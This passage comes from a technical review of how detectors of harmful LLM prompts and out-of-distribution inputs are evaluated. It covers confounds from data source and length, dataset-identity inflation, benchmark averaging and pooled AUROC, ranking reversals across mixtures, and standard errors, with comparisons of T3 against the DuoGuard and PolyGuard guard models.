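| Similarity to the safe mean | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length alone | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe mean minus unsafe mean | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |

Similarity to the safe mean was close to chance on the matched data, and response length did better than similarity with every encoder on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis. The difference of means beat both surface baselines everywhere, so the vectors did contain some information about safety. But the advantage was modest on BeaverTails, where the best AUROC for the difference of means was 0.622, compared with 0.561 for twelve features such as length, punctuation and capital letters.

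Matching the prompts also mattered. On the full collections, the prompt alone could strongly predict whether the response was unsafe, but on the matched ones it was almost useless as a predictor. A detector can therefore score well on an unmatched test by recognising prompts that tend to draw unsafe responses, without assessing the responses at all.

Between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe responses from other prompts were enough to recover most of the advantage of the difference of means. An unlabelled sample helped much less when only 5% of it was unsafe. Adding a modest number of harmful examples therefore helped this detector in a way that adding more safe ones could not have. Kadadekar limits this claim to detectors that measure similarity to a single mean. T3 and the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances use more information about the safe data, so they could do better on the same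 pairs.

### Scoring a fit on a dataset it has not seen

A detector that uses harmful or outlier examples can learn the wrong thing from them. Developers of image detectors often fit part of the score on OOD images and then check it on other images from the same OOD dataset. This check catches a score that has memorised individual images, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset. Lee and Kang measured the difference with a four-step procedure in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (October 2026).

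1. Split the ID validation images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset t into halves t_a and t_b.
2. Fit the score on A and t_a, and compute its AUROC on B and t_b. Call this w(t).
3. Fit the score again on A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets, and compute its AUROC on the same B and t_b. Call this h(t).
4. Average the difference over all the datasets T:

I = (1/|T|) Σ_t [ w(t) − h(t) ]

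Lee and Kang call I the inflation. w(t) and h(t) use the same test images and the same ID images for fitting, so they differ only in the OOD data used for fitting. For a linear fit on the features of ImageNet classifiers, the difference between them was 15.1 points of AUROC on the dataset SSB-hard, 7.6 on NINCO, 7.0 on Textures, 3.8 on iNaturalist and 2.8 on OpenImage-O. The inflation, which is the average of these differences, was 7.3 points.

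They ran this on 11 public ImageNet backbones with five OOD datasets, and on six architectures that they trained three times each on CIFAR-100, with six OOD datasets. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

| What is fitted | ImageNet, usual check | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, usual check | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
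| One constant, chosen on the dataset tested | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| One constant, chosen on a designated validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary statistics | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear fit on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The unfitted score in the top row compares an image's distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of its distances to all the class means. A linear fit on all features improves on it by 9.78 points on ImageNet under the usual check, but by only 2.52 points when the OOD dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, the apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14, so a team relying on the usual check would pick the worst detector in the table. The error rates change even more. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the ImageNet fit misses 5% of OOD images from a dataset it has seen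 and 35% from a new one. The CIFAR-100 fit misses 26% and 80%.

The inflation depended more on whether the input revealed which ID classes an image was close to than on the number of parameters. When Lee and Kang replaced the linear fit on the 13 statistics with increasingly large networks, up to 540,000 parameters, the held-out AUROC on ImageNet fell only from 90.15 to 89.81. They also gave the same fitting method an image's distances to all the class means, either in class order or sorted from smallest to largest. Sorting keeps every distance but hides which class it belongs to. On ImageNet the inflation was 8.33 points in class order and 3.11 when sorted, and on CIFAR-100 it was 16.83 and 6.83. With class order available, a fit could learn, for example, that images from Textures tend to lie near the class "honeycomb", which helps with more images from Textures but not with photographs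 of plants.

For linear scores, the effect has a simple geometry. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the mean of the ID data to the mean of OOD dataset t, in units scaled by the covariance, as in the Mahalanobis distance. A fit that has seen dataset t points along Δ_t and separates the two groups by ‖Δ_t‖ standard deviations. A fit on the other datasets points along their average displacement instead. If the angle between the two directions is θ_t, the separation is only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t, so the loss is

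‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

With a displacement of 2 and an angle of 60°, the separation falls from 2 to 1 and the AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.760. Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet backbone, the rank correlation between this formula's predictions and the measured loss was 0.973. The formula assumes that ID and OOD data have the same covariance, so it applies to the networks only by analogy.

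When Lee and Kang chose the single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset, its inflation was only −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, which is reassuring for ordinary tuning. Inflation was low partly because that choice already counts as held out for every test dataset except the validation dataset itself, which both benchmarks also use as a test set. The result supports choosing one number on a separate dataset, but compared with fitting nothing, the tuned constant gained only 0.3 points on ImageNet and lost 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

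Using several sources of OOD data reduced the problem. With distances in class order, the held-out AUROC on ImageNet rose from 84.80 when the fit used one other dataset to 90.11 when it used four, though the number of images also grew. Developers of guard models and of methods like kNNGuard also have to choose between one source and several when they collect harmful examples. Fifty examples from one benchmark may teach a detector to recognise that benchmark, and testing it on more examples from the same benchmark would not reveal this.

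T3 has no inflation in this sense because it isn't fitted on any harmful prompts. But the measure changes only the OOD data. The ID test data still come from the same source as the ID data used for fitting, and that shared source is what favours T3 in the test.

### When the reference data match the test

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues built their reference set of 206,000 safe examples from general instruction data and the safe portions of the benchmarks they tested on. If the safe test examples include harmless text from those benchmarks, a detector can't score well just by recognising where a text came from. But the reference set also covers the kinds of harmless text that appear in the test, and a new service may not be able to arrange that match.

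To measure what happens without that coverage, they added harmless text from HellaSwag (descriptions of everyday situations with possible endings) and the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, neither of which is in the reference set. FreqMask-KM had scored between 0.762 and 0.937 on the six language models in the main test. With the new text it scored between 0.265 and 0.750, and below 0.5 on three of the models. The second test may combine the harm categories differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The detector rated much of the unfamiliar harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text.

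The detector's optional adjustment, which used 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised its AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that a developer could collect such a small sample. However, the sample came from the same collections as the test examples, and this arrangement inflated the results in Lee and Kang's experiments. Testing on a third harmless collection, absent from both the reference set and the adjustment, would show whether the detector had become more tolerant of unfamiliar text or had only learned to accept HellaSwag and hh-rlhf.

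A small reference set can have the same advantage as a large one if its examples come from the domain being tested. The effect can be big enough to reverse a comparison, as in these invented AUROCs.

| | 100 prompts from the benchmark's source | 100 general prompts | 40,000 general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Method B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

B is better in every column. But if one paper reports A with 100 prompts from the benchmark's source and another reports B with 40,000 general prompts, A appears better, 0.94 to 0.92, with 1/400 of the data. The mistake can also favor the detector trained on more data, when a large corpus happens to include the benchmark's safe examples and a small general one doesn't. A researcher comparing amounts of training data therefore has to vary source and size separately.

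### Controls for the source of the data

The most direct control is to take safe and harmful examples from one source. HatEval and OffensEval, two of T3's toxicity benchmarks, include tweets that annotators labelled harmless. A researcher could score these with the fitted T3 and compute a second AUROC for hateful against harmless tweets. If it stayed near 0.99, format would no longer plausibly explain the original result, but if it fell to 0.6, most of that result would have come from recognising tweets.

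Format can be a legitimate clue in a two-source test, because some real attacks, such as long strings of random characters, look unlike ordinary requests. But an attacker can usually change a request's format easily, and harmless users also paste in tweets, code and half-finished sentences. The second AUROC is therefore worth reporting even for a service that is willing to block odd formats.

Matched pairs hold the topic or the prompt constant. They are often a harder test than live traffic, where harmful requests also differ from safe ones by topic. A low AUROC on matched pairs shows that the detector relies on something the pairs hold constant, but the detector may still be useful.

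Baselines that use only length or format take almost no work to run, and they work on any benchmark, including one that a researcher can't rebuild. The researcher should use separate data to choose whether longer or shorter text counts as harmful, as Kadadekar did. Ganguly and colleagues list no baselines of this kind. If length alone reached an AUROC of 0.95 on one of their benchmarks, T3's 0.99 there would be much weaker evidence that it detects harm than the same score on a benchmark where length gets 0.5.

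Holding out whole datasets is an older idea than Lee and Kang's paper, and they don't claim it as their own. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little proposed it in 2018 as OD-test, in work later published as *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Sample Detectors*. They argued that a test with two datasets, one of ordinary inputs and one of outliers, gives optimistic results because the outliers a system meets in use may differ from those available during development. OD-test uses three datasets: ordinary inputs, one set of outliers for fitting or choosing a threshold, and a different set of outliers for the test. For harmful prompts, the results in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* are a good reason to add a fourth dataset, made up of harmless text from a source the developers have not used.

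Researchers also need to check the OOD files for in-distribution items. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*, found that more than half of the images in some OOD datasets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's classes. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") and checked every image in it individually.

Such errors lower the score of a detector that behaves correctly. If a share c of the supposed OOD images are really ID and a perfect detector scores them like any other ID image, its AUROC is 1 − c/2, or 0.75 when c is one half. A detector that recognises the dataset by its photographic style would get 1.0 on the same files. Removing the mislabelled images doesn't rule out that shortcut, as the 7.6 points of inflation on NINCO show, so both inspection and the hold-out test are needed. For prompts, the equivalent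 inspection is to read a sample of those labelled harmful and count the requests that a service ought to answer.

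## How an average across benchmarks hides failures in single domains

Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.99 on nine benchmarks and 0.45 on the tenth, while detector B has 0.93 on all ten. A ranks first by average, with a mean of 0.936 to B's 0.930. But if the tenth benchmark contains requests about self-harm, A does worse than chance on those requests, which the average doesn't show.

In an average, gains in some domains can make up for a loss in another. A is 0.06 ahead on each of nine benchmarks, or 0.54 in total, and 0.48 behind on the tenth, which covers self-harm. If the self-harm benchmark has weight w and the others share the rest equally, A's average is 0.99 − 0.54w, which falls below the other detector's 0.93 once w exceeds about 0.111. A therefore leads at the current weight of 10% but would trail at 12%. The weight is 10% only because there are ten benchmarks, so it need not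 reflect how often people ask about self-harm.

### T3 and PolyGuard on 18 benchmarks

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 18 benchmarks in four groups: six of toxic text, six of attacks and other harmful requests, OR-Bench, and five sets of prompts that break the rules of one domain, such as human resources (HR) or computer code. The table gives the AUROCs of both versions of T3 and two guard models.

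| Benchmark | T3 (SVM) | T3 (Gaussian mixture) | DuoGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 0.925 | 0.879 | 0.790 |
| Davidson | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.895 | 0.879 |
| HASOC | 0.963 | 0.920 | 0.824 | 0.788 |
| HatEval | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.789 | 0.888 |
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.827 | 0.783 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.968 | 0.928 | 0.793 | 0.735 |
| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.824 | 0.867 |
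| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.807 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.801 | 0.860 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.682 | 0.790 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.850 |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.842 | 0.801 |
| OR-Bench | 0.934 | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.872 |
| Code | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.536 | 0.553 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.757 | 0.735 |
| Education | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.663 | 0.446 |
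| HR | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.636 | 0.420 |
| Social media | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

T3 with an SVM averages 0.906 over all 18 benchmarks, compared with 0.755 for PolyGuard. But PolyGuard scores higher on the six benchmarks from AdvBench to XSTest, with 0.829 to T3's 0.763. T3's lowest scores are on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, and XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous.

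The overall lead depends heavily on which benchmarks count and how.

| Benchmarks in the average | T3 (SVM) | PolyGuard | T3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of toxic text | 0.979 | 0.811 | 0.168 |
| Six of attacks and harmful requests | 0.763 | 0.829 | −0.066 |
| Both of these groups | 0.871 | 0.820 | 0.051 |
| All 18 | 0.906 | 0.755 | 0.152 |
| All 18, with the five domain sets counted as one | 0.884 | 0.806 | 0.078 |

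The five domain sets supply about three quarters of T3's total lead, although they all come from one dataset. Counting that dataset once instead of five times cuts the lead in half. The dataset and the guard model are both called PolyGuard, but they appear to be separate projects. Ganguly and colleagues write that guard models such as PolyGuard do poorly "even on their intended domains", but that description may not apply to this model.

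PolyGuard's AUROCs of 0.446 on education and 0.420 on HR could also understate what it can detect, because its scores take only a few values. Scoring Llama Guard 3-1B with logits instead of fixed values raised its mean AUROC on the same five sets from 0.690 to 0.814. This mean is still far below T3's 0.986, although the safe and harmful prompts come from different sources, which may favour T3 here too.

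T3's lead over PolyGuard nevertheless doesn't depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. If benchmarks are weighted equally within the attack group and equally outside it, the attack group would need about 80% of the total weight for PolyGuard to catch up. With the other 12 benchmarks unchanged, that would take 48 attack benchmarks with results like these six. A reader who wants one detector for the whole collection has good reason to prefer T3, but the average is misleading for a reader who mainly handles requests like those in BeaverTails or XSTest.

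### Why T3 does poorly on BeaverTails and XSTest

Ganguly and colleagues say T3 is strong against direct attacks but that subtler attacks "remain challenging for all methods". They argue that OOD methods work when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions and fail when the regions overlap. They suggest using T3 as a fast first filter and sending prompts near the boundary to a model that can reason about intent.

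The general explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't apply it to BeaverTails or XSTest. Models trained on labelled harm detect better on both benchmarks. DuoGuard scores 0.853 on BeaverTails and 0.842 on XSTest, and PolyGuard scores 0.807 and 0.801.

The simpler distance methods provide some evidence of overlap. On BeaverTails, the k-nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC of 0.221, so in 78% of pairs the harmful prompt was closer to the reference set than the safe test prompt was. The Mahalanobis distance also rates the harmful prompts as more typical than the safe ones, with AUROCs of 0.252 on BeaverTails and 0.229 on XSTest. Short, plainly worded questions may lie near the centre of a corpus of instructions, while many safe prompts are long or specialised and lie further out.

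Distance alone can't explain the whole pattern, because T3 reaches an AUROC of 0.958 on AdvBench even though the nearest-neighbour AUROC there is also low, at 0.425. T3 may do well on AdvBench because the dataset consists of similarly worded commands, and T3's recall and coverage measures respond to clusters of similar test prompts. Such clusters are probably less common in BeaverTails and XSTest. If this explanation is right, T3's AUROC on AdvBench would fall when the attacks arrived one at a time among ordinary prompts, but nobody appears to have tested this.

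### Comparing scores from different domains

An average of separate AUROCs can also miss failures that appear only when scores are compared across benchmarks. When each benchmark has its own ID set, each AUROC compares OOD inputs only with ID inputs from the same benchmark. A live service usually applies one threshold to all its traffic, so a harmful chat message has to score higher than safe code as well as safe chat.

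Pooled AUROC includes these comparisons. Let pᵢ be the share of OOD inputs that come from domain i, and let qⱼ be the share of ID inputs that come from domain j. Let Aᵢⱼ be the probability that a random OOD input from domain i scores higher than a random ID input from domain j, with ties counted as half. A random pair from the merged data combines domains i and j with probability pᵢqⱼ, and the detector then orders it correctly with probability Aᵢⱼ. Adding up all the combinations gives

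pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ Aᵢⱼ

With ten domains, the sum has 100 terms. A benchmark average with separate ID sets uses only the ten terms in which i = j and gives each a weight of 1/10. In a pooled AUROC with equal shares, those ten terms together have 10% of the weight, and the other 90 compare inputs from different domains.

Suppose a detector gives the following ranges of scores.

| | Safe | Harmful |
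|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Code | 5 to 6 | 7 to 8 |

The AUROC is 1 for chat and 1 for code, so the benchmark average is 1. But harmful chat always scores lower than safe code, so one of the four values of Aᵢⱼ is 0. If chat and code each make up half of the harmful prompts and half of the safe prompts, the pooled AUROC is 0.75. If 90% of harmful prompts are chat and half of safe prompts are code, the pooled AUROC is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A threshold low enough to catch harmful chat would also flag all safe code.

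The service could fix this by setting a separate threshold for each domain, if it can identify each prompt's domain. The benchmark average would then be the more relevant summary, because the service wouldn't need to compare chat scores with code scores. Without separate thresholds, the average leaves out most of the comparisons that matter.

Pooled AUROC can also overstate a detector's performance. Suppose a detector gives every piece of code a score of 1 and every chat message a score of 0. If 90% of harmful prompts are code and 90% of safe prompts are chat, 81% of harmful-safe pairs are in the right order, 1% are in the wrong order and 18% are ties. With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the detector can't distinguish safe from harmful within either domain. This is a source confound again, and it would show up as an AUROC of 0.5 in each domain.

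When all the benchmarks share one ID set, as 17 of T3's 18 do (OR-Bench has its own safe prompts), the formula reduces to a sum over the kinds of harm:

pooled AUROC = Σᵢ pᵢ Aᵢ

The benchmark average is then the AUROC for a mix in which every kind of harm is equally common. For T3, for example, the mix contains as many HR violations as hateful tweets. Merging the benchmark files without weights would also produce an arbitrary mix. Ganguly and colleagues used up to 10,000 texts from each toxicity benchmark but apparently only 200 attacks from HarmBench, so a toxicity benchmark with 10,000 texts would have 50 times HarmBench's weight.

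The formula assumes that a prompt's score doesn't depend on the other prompts in the test. T3's scores do depend on them, through recall and coverage, so its AUROC on a real mixture could differ from the weighted mean of its separate results. A researcher would have to run T3 on the mixture to find out.

### Rankings that reverse when the mix changes

A detector can outperform another in every domain and still do worse when the domains are merged. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) examines when this happens for scores that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. The same mathematics applies to OOD detection, with OOD inputs in place of wrong answers.

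In their set-up, the data in each group stay the same and only the groups' shares of the traffic change. Let m_g be group g's share of all inputs, π_g the share of its inputs that are positive, and P the overall share of positives. Let d_gh be the first score's value of A_gh minus the second's. The difference in pooled AUROC is

Σ_g Σ_h m_g m_h π_g (1 − π_h) d_gh / [P(1 − P)]

Each m is multiplied by another m, so the result for a mixture is not a weighted average of the results for the separate groups.

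Suppose half the inputs in each of two groups are positive, and the first score leads by 0.04 within the first group and by 0.09 within the second. It leads or ties in every mixture of the groups if and only if its average deficit on comparisons between them is at most √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06. With a deficit of 0.07, it loses by about 0.005 when 60% of the inputs come from the first group.

Checking every pair of groups is not enough when there are more than two. In one construction by Movahhedrad and colleagues, the first score is perfect within each group but orders inputs from different groups by group alone. If half of each group is positive, a cross-group pair is in the right order half the time, and the pooled AUROC is

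½ + ½ Σ_g m_g²

The first score has an AUROC of 1 in any single group and at least 0.75 in any mixture of two, while the second has an AUROC of 0.708 in every mixture. The first score is therefore better for one or two groups, but in an equal mixture of three its AUROC is only 0.667, which is lower than the second's. Similar examples provably exist for larger numbers of groups, so a ranking can hold in every mixture of up to nine groups and reverse when a tenth is added.

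They also prove that deciding whether one score wins or ties in every mixture is coNP-hard. Once a mixture that reverses the ranking is found, it is quick to verify. But every known method for ruling out all such mixtures can, in the worst case, take time that grows extremely fast with the number of groups. The check can still be practical for a small benchmark, and they solved it exactly for four groups.

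For more groups, they test a grid of mixtures whose shares are all multiples of 1/m. They then correct for the mixtures between the grid points. If γ is the smallest lead on the grid and b is the largest lead in any single group, the lead in every mixture is at least

(mγ − b) / (m − 1)

With m = 4, γ = 0.02 and b = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.01, which proves that the ranking always holds. With b = 0.10 the bound is −0.007, so the result is undecided even though the same score did better on every mixture on the grid.

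For harmful prompts, the mix of attacks may change while the mix of ordinary requests stays the same. Movahhedrad and colleagues note that if the positive and negative mixes can vary independently, the smallest lead is the smallest value of d_gh. A researcher could then compute every Aᵢⱼ for both detectors and check that one detector is at least as good in every cell. With one shared ID set, that detector only has to be at least as good on every benchmark. T3 with an SVM fails this check against PolyGuard because it loses on four of the 18 benchmarks.

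### How often real rankings reverse

Such reversals occur in real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four question-answering tasks. They compared all 595 pairs of 35 uncertainty scores, using half the data to find reversals and the other half to confirm them. In the confirmation half, one score beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs, but in 66 of those pairs the other score won on some mixture of the tasks.

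The reversals can be large. One score based on per-token uncertainty beat a Mahalanobis-type score by at least 0.087 on every task and by 0.151 when the four tasks had equal shares, but lost by 0.123 in another mixture. How much the traffic must shift to cause a reversal also matters to an operator. For a different pair of scores, moving about 13% of the traffic between tasks was enough to put the losing score ahead by 0.01 in the first half of the data, while the second half required about 17%.

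These results depend on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. They found 62 reversals of this kind in the first half of the data, and only 13 persisted in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer. Every reversal also appeared in some mixture of two tasks, so none matched the constructed examples that need three or more groups.

Replacing each score with its rank among scores from the same task put the tasks on the same scale and removed all 66 reversals. If a score has exactly the same distribution in every group, winning or tying within each group guarantees winning or tying in every mixture. Ranking prompts this way requires knowing each prompt's domain, and it discards useful information if some domains contain a larger share of harmful prompts.

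A second study used images from ImageNet-C, which adds 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to ordinary photographs. Movahhedrad and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 classifier on 1,000 photographs, each altered by every type of corruption at three levels of severity. They compared four confidence scores in pairs as predictors of the classifier's mistakes, making six comparisons at each severity and 18 in total. The classifier's error rate ranged from 24.7% to 93.0% across corruption types and severities, so the mix of corruptions could have greatly affected the comparisons.

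In 15 of the 18 comparisons, one score won in all four families of corruptions. All 15 rankings held for every mixture of families on separate photographs. When the 15 corruption types were considered separately, 14 comparisons had a consistent winner. The grid test confirmed ten of these winners, left three undecided and found a reversal of at least 0.05 in one.

Replacing scores with ranks gave the same counts on ImageNet-C, which suggests that incomparable scales did not cause that reversal. The reversal may have happened because one score was no longer the best on every corruption type in the new photographs. The study covered one classifier and four closely related scores, so its stable rankings are weak evidence about detectors as different as T3 and PolyGuard.

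### Medians, minimums, wins and ranks

The table summarizes the T3 results using alternatives to the mean, each of which loses different information. A detector wins a benchmark if it has the highest AUROC of the four detectors, and its mean rank ranges from 1 if it is always best to 4 if it is always worst.

| | Mean | Median | Minimum | Benchmarks won | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 (SVM) | 0.906 | 0.966 | 0.580 | 10 | 1.78 |
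| T3 (Gaussian mixture) | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.679 | 4 | 2.11 |
| DuoGuard | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.536 | 2 | 2.97 |
| PolyGuard | 0.755 | 0.790 | 0.420 | 2 | 3.14 |

The two versions of T3 have almost the same mean, but their AUROCs differ by about 0.1 on BeaverTails, XSTest and JailbreakBench. Only the minimum ranks the version with a Gaussian mixture higher. All five summaries rank both versions of T3 above both guard models, even though both guard models beat both versions of T3 on BeaverTails and XSTest. Only the full table shows this, but it doesn't settle which detector to use, and readers can pick out the rows that support the choice they already prefer.

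The median hides failures even more than the mean does. If T3 with an SVM had an AUROC of 0.5 on all six attack benchmarks, its median would still be 0.966. Medians are more informative when researchers also give them for separate kinds of failure. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.886 for a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, over 31 benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception and privacy violations. It also plots the result for each benchmark and the median for each type of failure.

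The minimum reveals a failure like detector A's, but it depends on one benchmark, which may be small, mislabelled or irrelevant to the user. It also tends to fall as benchmarks are added. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.93 on ten benchmarks and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, its lowest result will be about 0.90 on average, just by chance. The minimum is therefore a fair comparison only between detectors tested on the same benchmarks, and it should be reported with the name of the worst benchmark.

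Win counts ignore the size of each win, as they did in the comparison by Tajwar and colleagues. Detector A beats B on nine of ten benchmarks, so a win count makes A look even better than the mean does. Guo and colleagues reduce the problem by counting differences below 0.005 as ties, but a loss of 0.48 still counts the same as a loss of 0.006.

Mean rank has the same weakness, and it also depends on which other detectors are in the table. If the table contains only X and Y, and X beats Y on two of three benchmarks, their mean ranks are 1.33 and 1.67. Adding two detectors that fall between Y and X on the third benchmark and below both on the others changes X's ranks to 1, 1 and 4, for a mean of 2, while Y keeps its mean of 1.67. Y now ranks ahead of X, although neither detector's results have changed.

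### Reporting a distribution over 264 settings

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 detectors on neural networks that predict properties of materials. Each of their 264 settings combines a property, such as refractive index, with a network architecture and a group of unfamiliar materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals. They trained each network three times and reported several summaries of the results side by side. The table shows three detectors and a linear probe, which is a classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD materials to test whether the network's vectors can be used to tell them apart at all.

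| | Mean AUROC | Median AUROC | Settings won | Share of settings above 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to nearest training example | 0.531 | 0.507 | 54.8 | 13.5% |
| Length of the vector | 0.500 | 0.500 | 23.3 | 6.1% |
| Mahalanobis-type detector | 0.513 | 0.504 | 3.7 | 8.5% |
| Linear probe | 0.543 | 0.500 | not counted | 16.4% |

The length of the vector won more than six times as many settings as the Mahalanobis-type detector, despite a lower mean, a lower median and fewer settings above 0.55. One of the 15 detectors has to win each setting even when all of them are close to chance, and an equal split would give each detector 17.6 wins. The win count is therefore a poor guide here to which detector is useful.

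The linear probe's results show why a mean should be reported with a median. Its median AUROC was exactly 0.500 and its mean was 0.543, which indicates that it did well in a minority of settings, in some of which the AUROC was close to 1. Many of these good results were for two of the five properties. The probe averaged about 0.60 for refractive index and for shear modulus (a measure of stiffness), but between 0.494 and 0.500 for the other three, so the overall mean doesn't describe its performance on any single property.

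Yu and colleagues conclude that for the first two properties the vectors contain information that the detectors fail to use, but this conclusion also depends on averaging. Their rule requires the probe to lead by at least 0.05. It leads the mean of all 15 detectors by 0.078 and 0.076, but the best detector by only 0.031 and 0.040, so comparing it with the best detector would move both properties to a "mixed" category.

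In the 153 settings where the network's predictions were worse on unfamiliar materials, a doubling of the error was associated with an increase of about 0.18 in the AUROC of cosine similarity. The size of the error explained 45% of the variation in AUROC across those settings. A user could apply this kind of analysis to identify which new settings are likely to resemble the successful ones, but here they would need labelled OOD data to measure the error.

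### Weights chosen by the user

A team that knows roughly what harmful prompts it receives can weight the benchmarks to match that mix instead of equally. When the benchmarks share one ID set, the weighted average estimates the pooled AUROC for the mix. If a team expects 30% of its harmful prompts to resemble BeaverTails, 30% to resemble XSTest, and the rest to be spread evenly over the other 15 benchmarks that use T3's safe corpus, DuoGuard averages 0.812 and PolyGuard 0.779. T3 with an SVM has the lowest average of the three, 0.735, even though it leads both guard models by a wide margin on the toxicity benchmarks.

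Few teams know these shares precisely, so a range is more useful than a single set of weights. In the same example, T3 with an SVM beats DuoGuard when BeaverTails and XSTest together make up less than about 42% of harmful prompts, and it beats PolyGuard when they make up less than about 50%. A team that expects a share of 5% to 20% can therefore choose T3 over either guard model, but one that expects 30% to 60% needs better information about its traffic or a combination of detectors.

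Researchers can misuse custom weights by choosing them after seeing which ones favour their method. Movahhedrad and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers justify any range of mixes used to support a claim about deployment on grounds other than the test results. For example, they could use a count of the harmful prompts that a service received last month, although attackers may change the mix once they learn which prompts get through.

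## How much results vary with a hundred references, and what happens at a threshold

If a detector with 100 reference prompts has an AUROC of 0.90, that number depends partly on which test prompts and which references happened to be chosen. The usual error bar covers only the variation from the choice of test prompts.

### The error from the test sample

The standard error of an AUROC is the typical distance between the measured value and the value that an unlimited supply of test inputs would give. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out a formula for it in a study of medical scans. Let A be the AUROC, and let n_O and n_I be the numbers of OOD and ID test inputs. Then

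SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_O − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_I − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_O × n_I) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score higher than one random ID input. Q₂ is the probability that one random OOD input scores higher than two random ID inputs. The formula includes them because the pairs share inputs. With 100 inputs of each class there are 10,000 pairs, but one badly scored OOD input can put 100 of them in the wrong order.

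When only the AUROC is known, a common approximation is Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.90 with 100 inputs of each class, these are 0.818 and 0.853, so

SE = √[(0.09 + 0.81 + 4.22) / 10,000] = 0.023

The 95% interval then runs from about 0.856 to 0.944. If the 10,000 pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.003.

| OOD test inputs | ID test inputs | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.90 |
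|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 |

Adding thousands of safe test prompts, which are usually easier to find, barely helps here if there are still only 100 harmful ones. This asymmetry comes from the approximation's assumption that OOD scores are more spread out than ID scores. A researcher who has the scores can avoid the assumption by using DeLong's method, which estimates the error directly from the scores, or a bootstrap, which resamples the test inputs many times and recomputes the AUROC each time. But the approximation is often good enough. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with DeLong's method on forty sets of results from a program that predicts how molecules bind. The two methods agreed closely, and disagreed most on sets with only eight and sixteen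 positives.

Testing two detectors on the same inputs makes their difference more precise, because a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated test samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

When both standard errors are 0.023, the standard error of the difference is 0.032 for r = 0 and 0.014 for r = 0.8. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) has a table for finding r from the correlation between the two sets of scores.

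Small differences still require large test sets. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many inputs per class give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement on an AUROC of 0.80, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement of 0.10 required between 36 and 142 inputs per class, and detecting an improvement of 0.02 required between 909 and 3,709. The low figures apply when scores are continuous and correlate strongly between the two tests. For AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92, as in one version of the opening case, the approximation above gives about 900 prompts per class if r is 0.5.

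### The error from the reference draw

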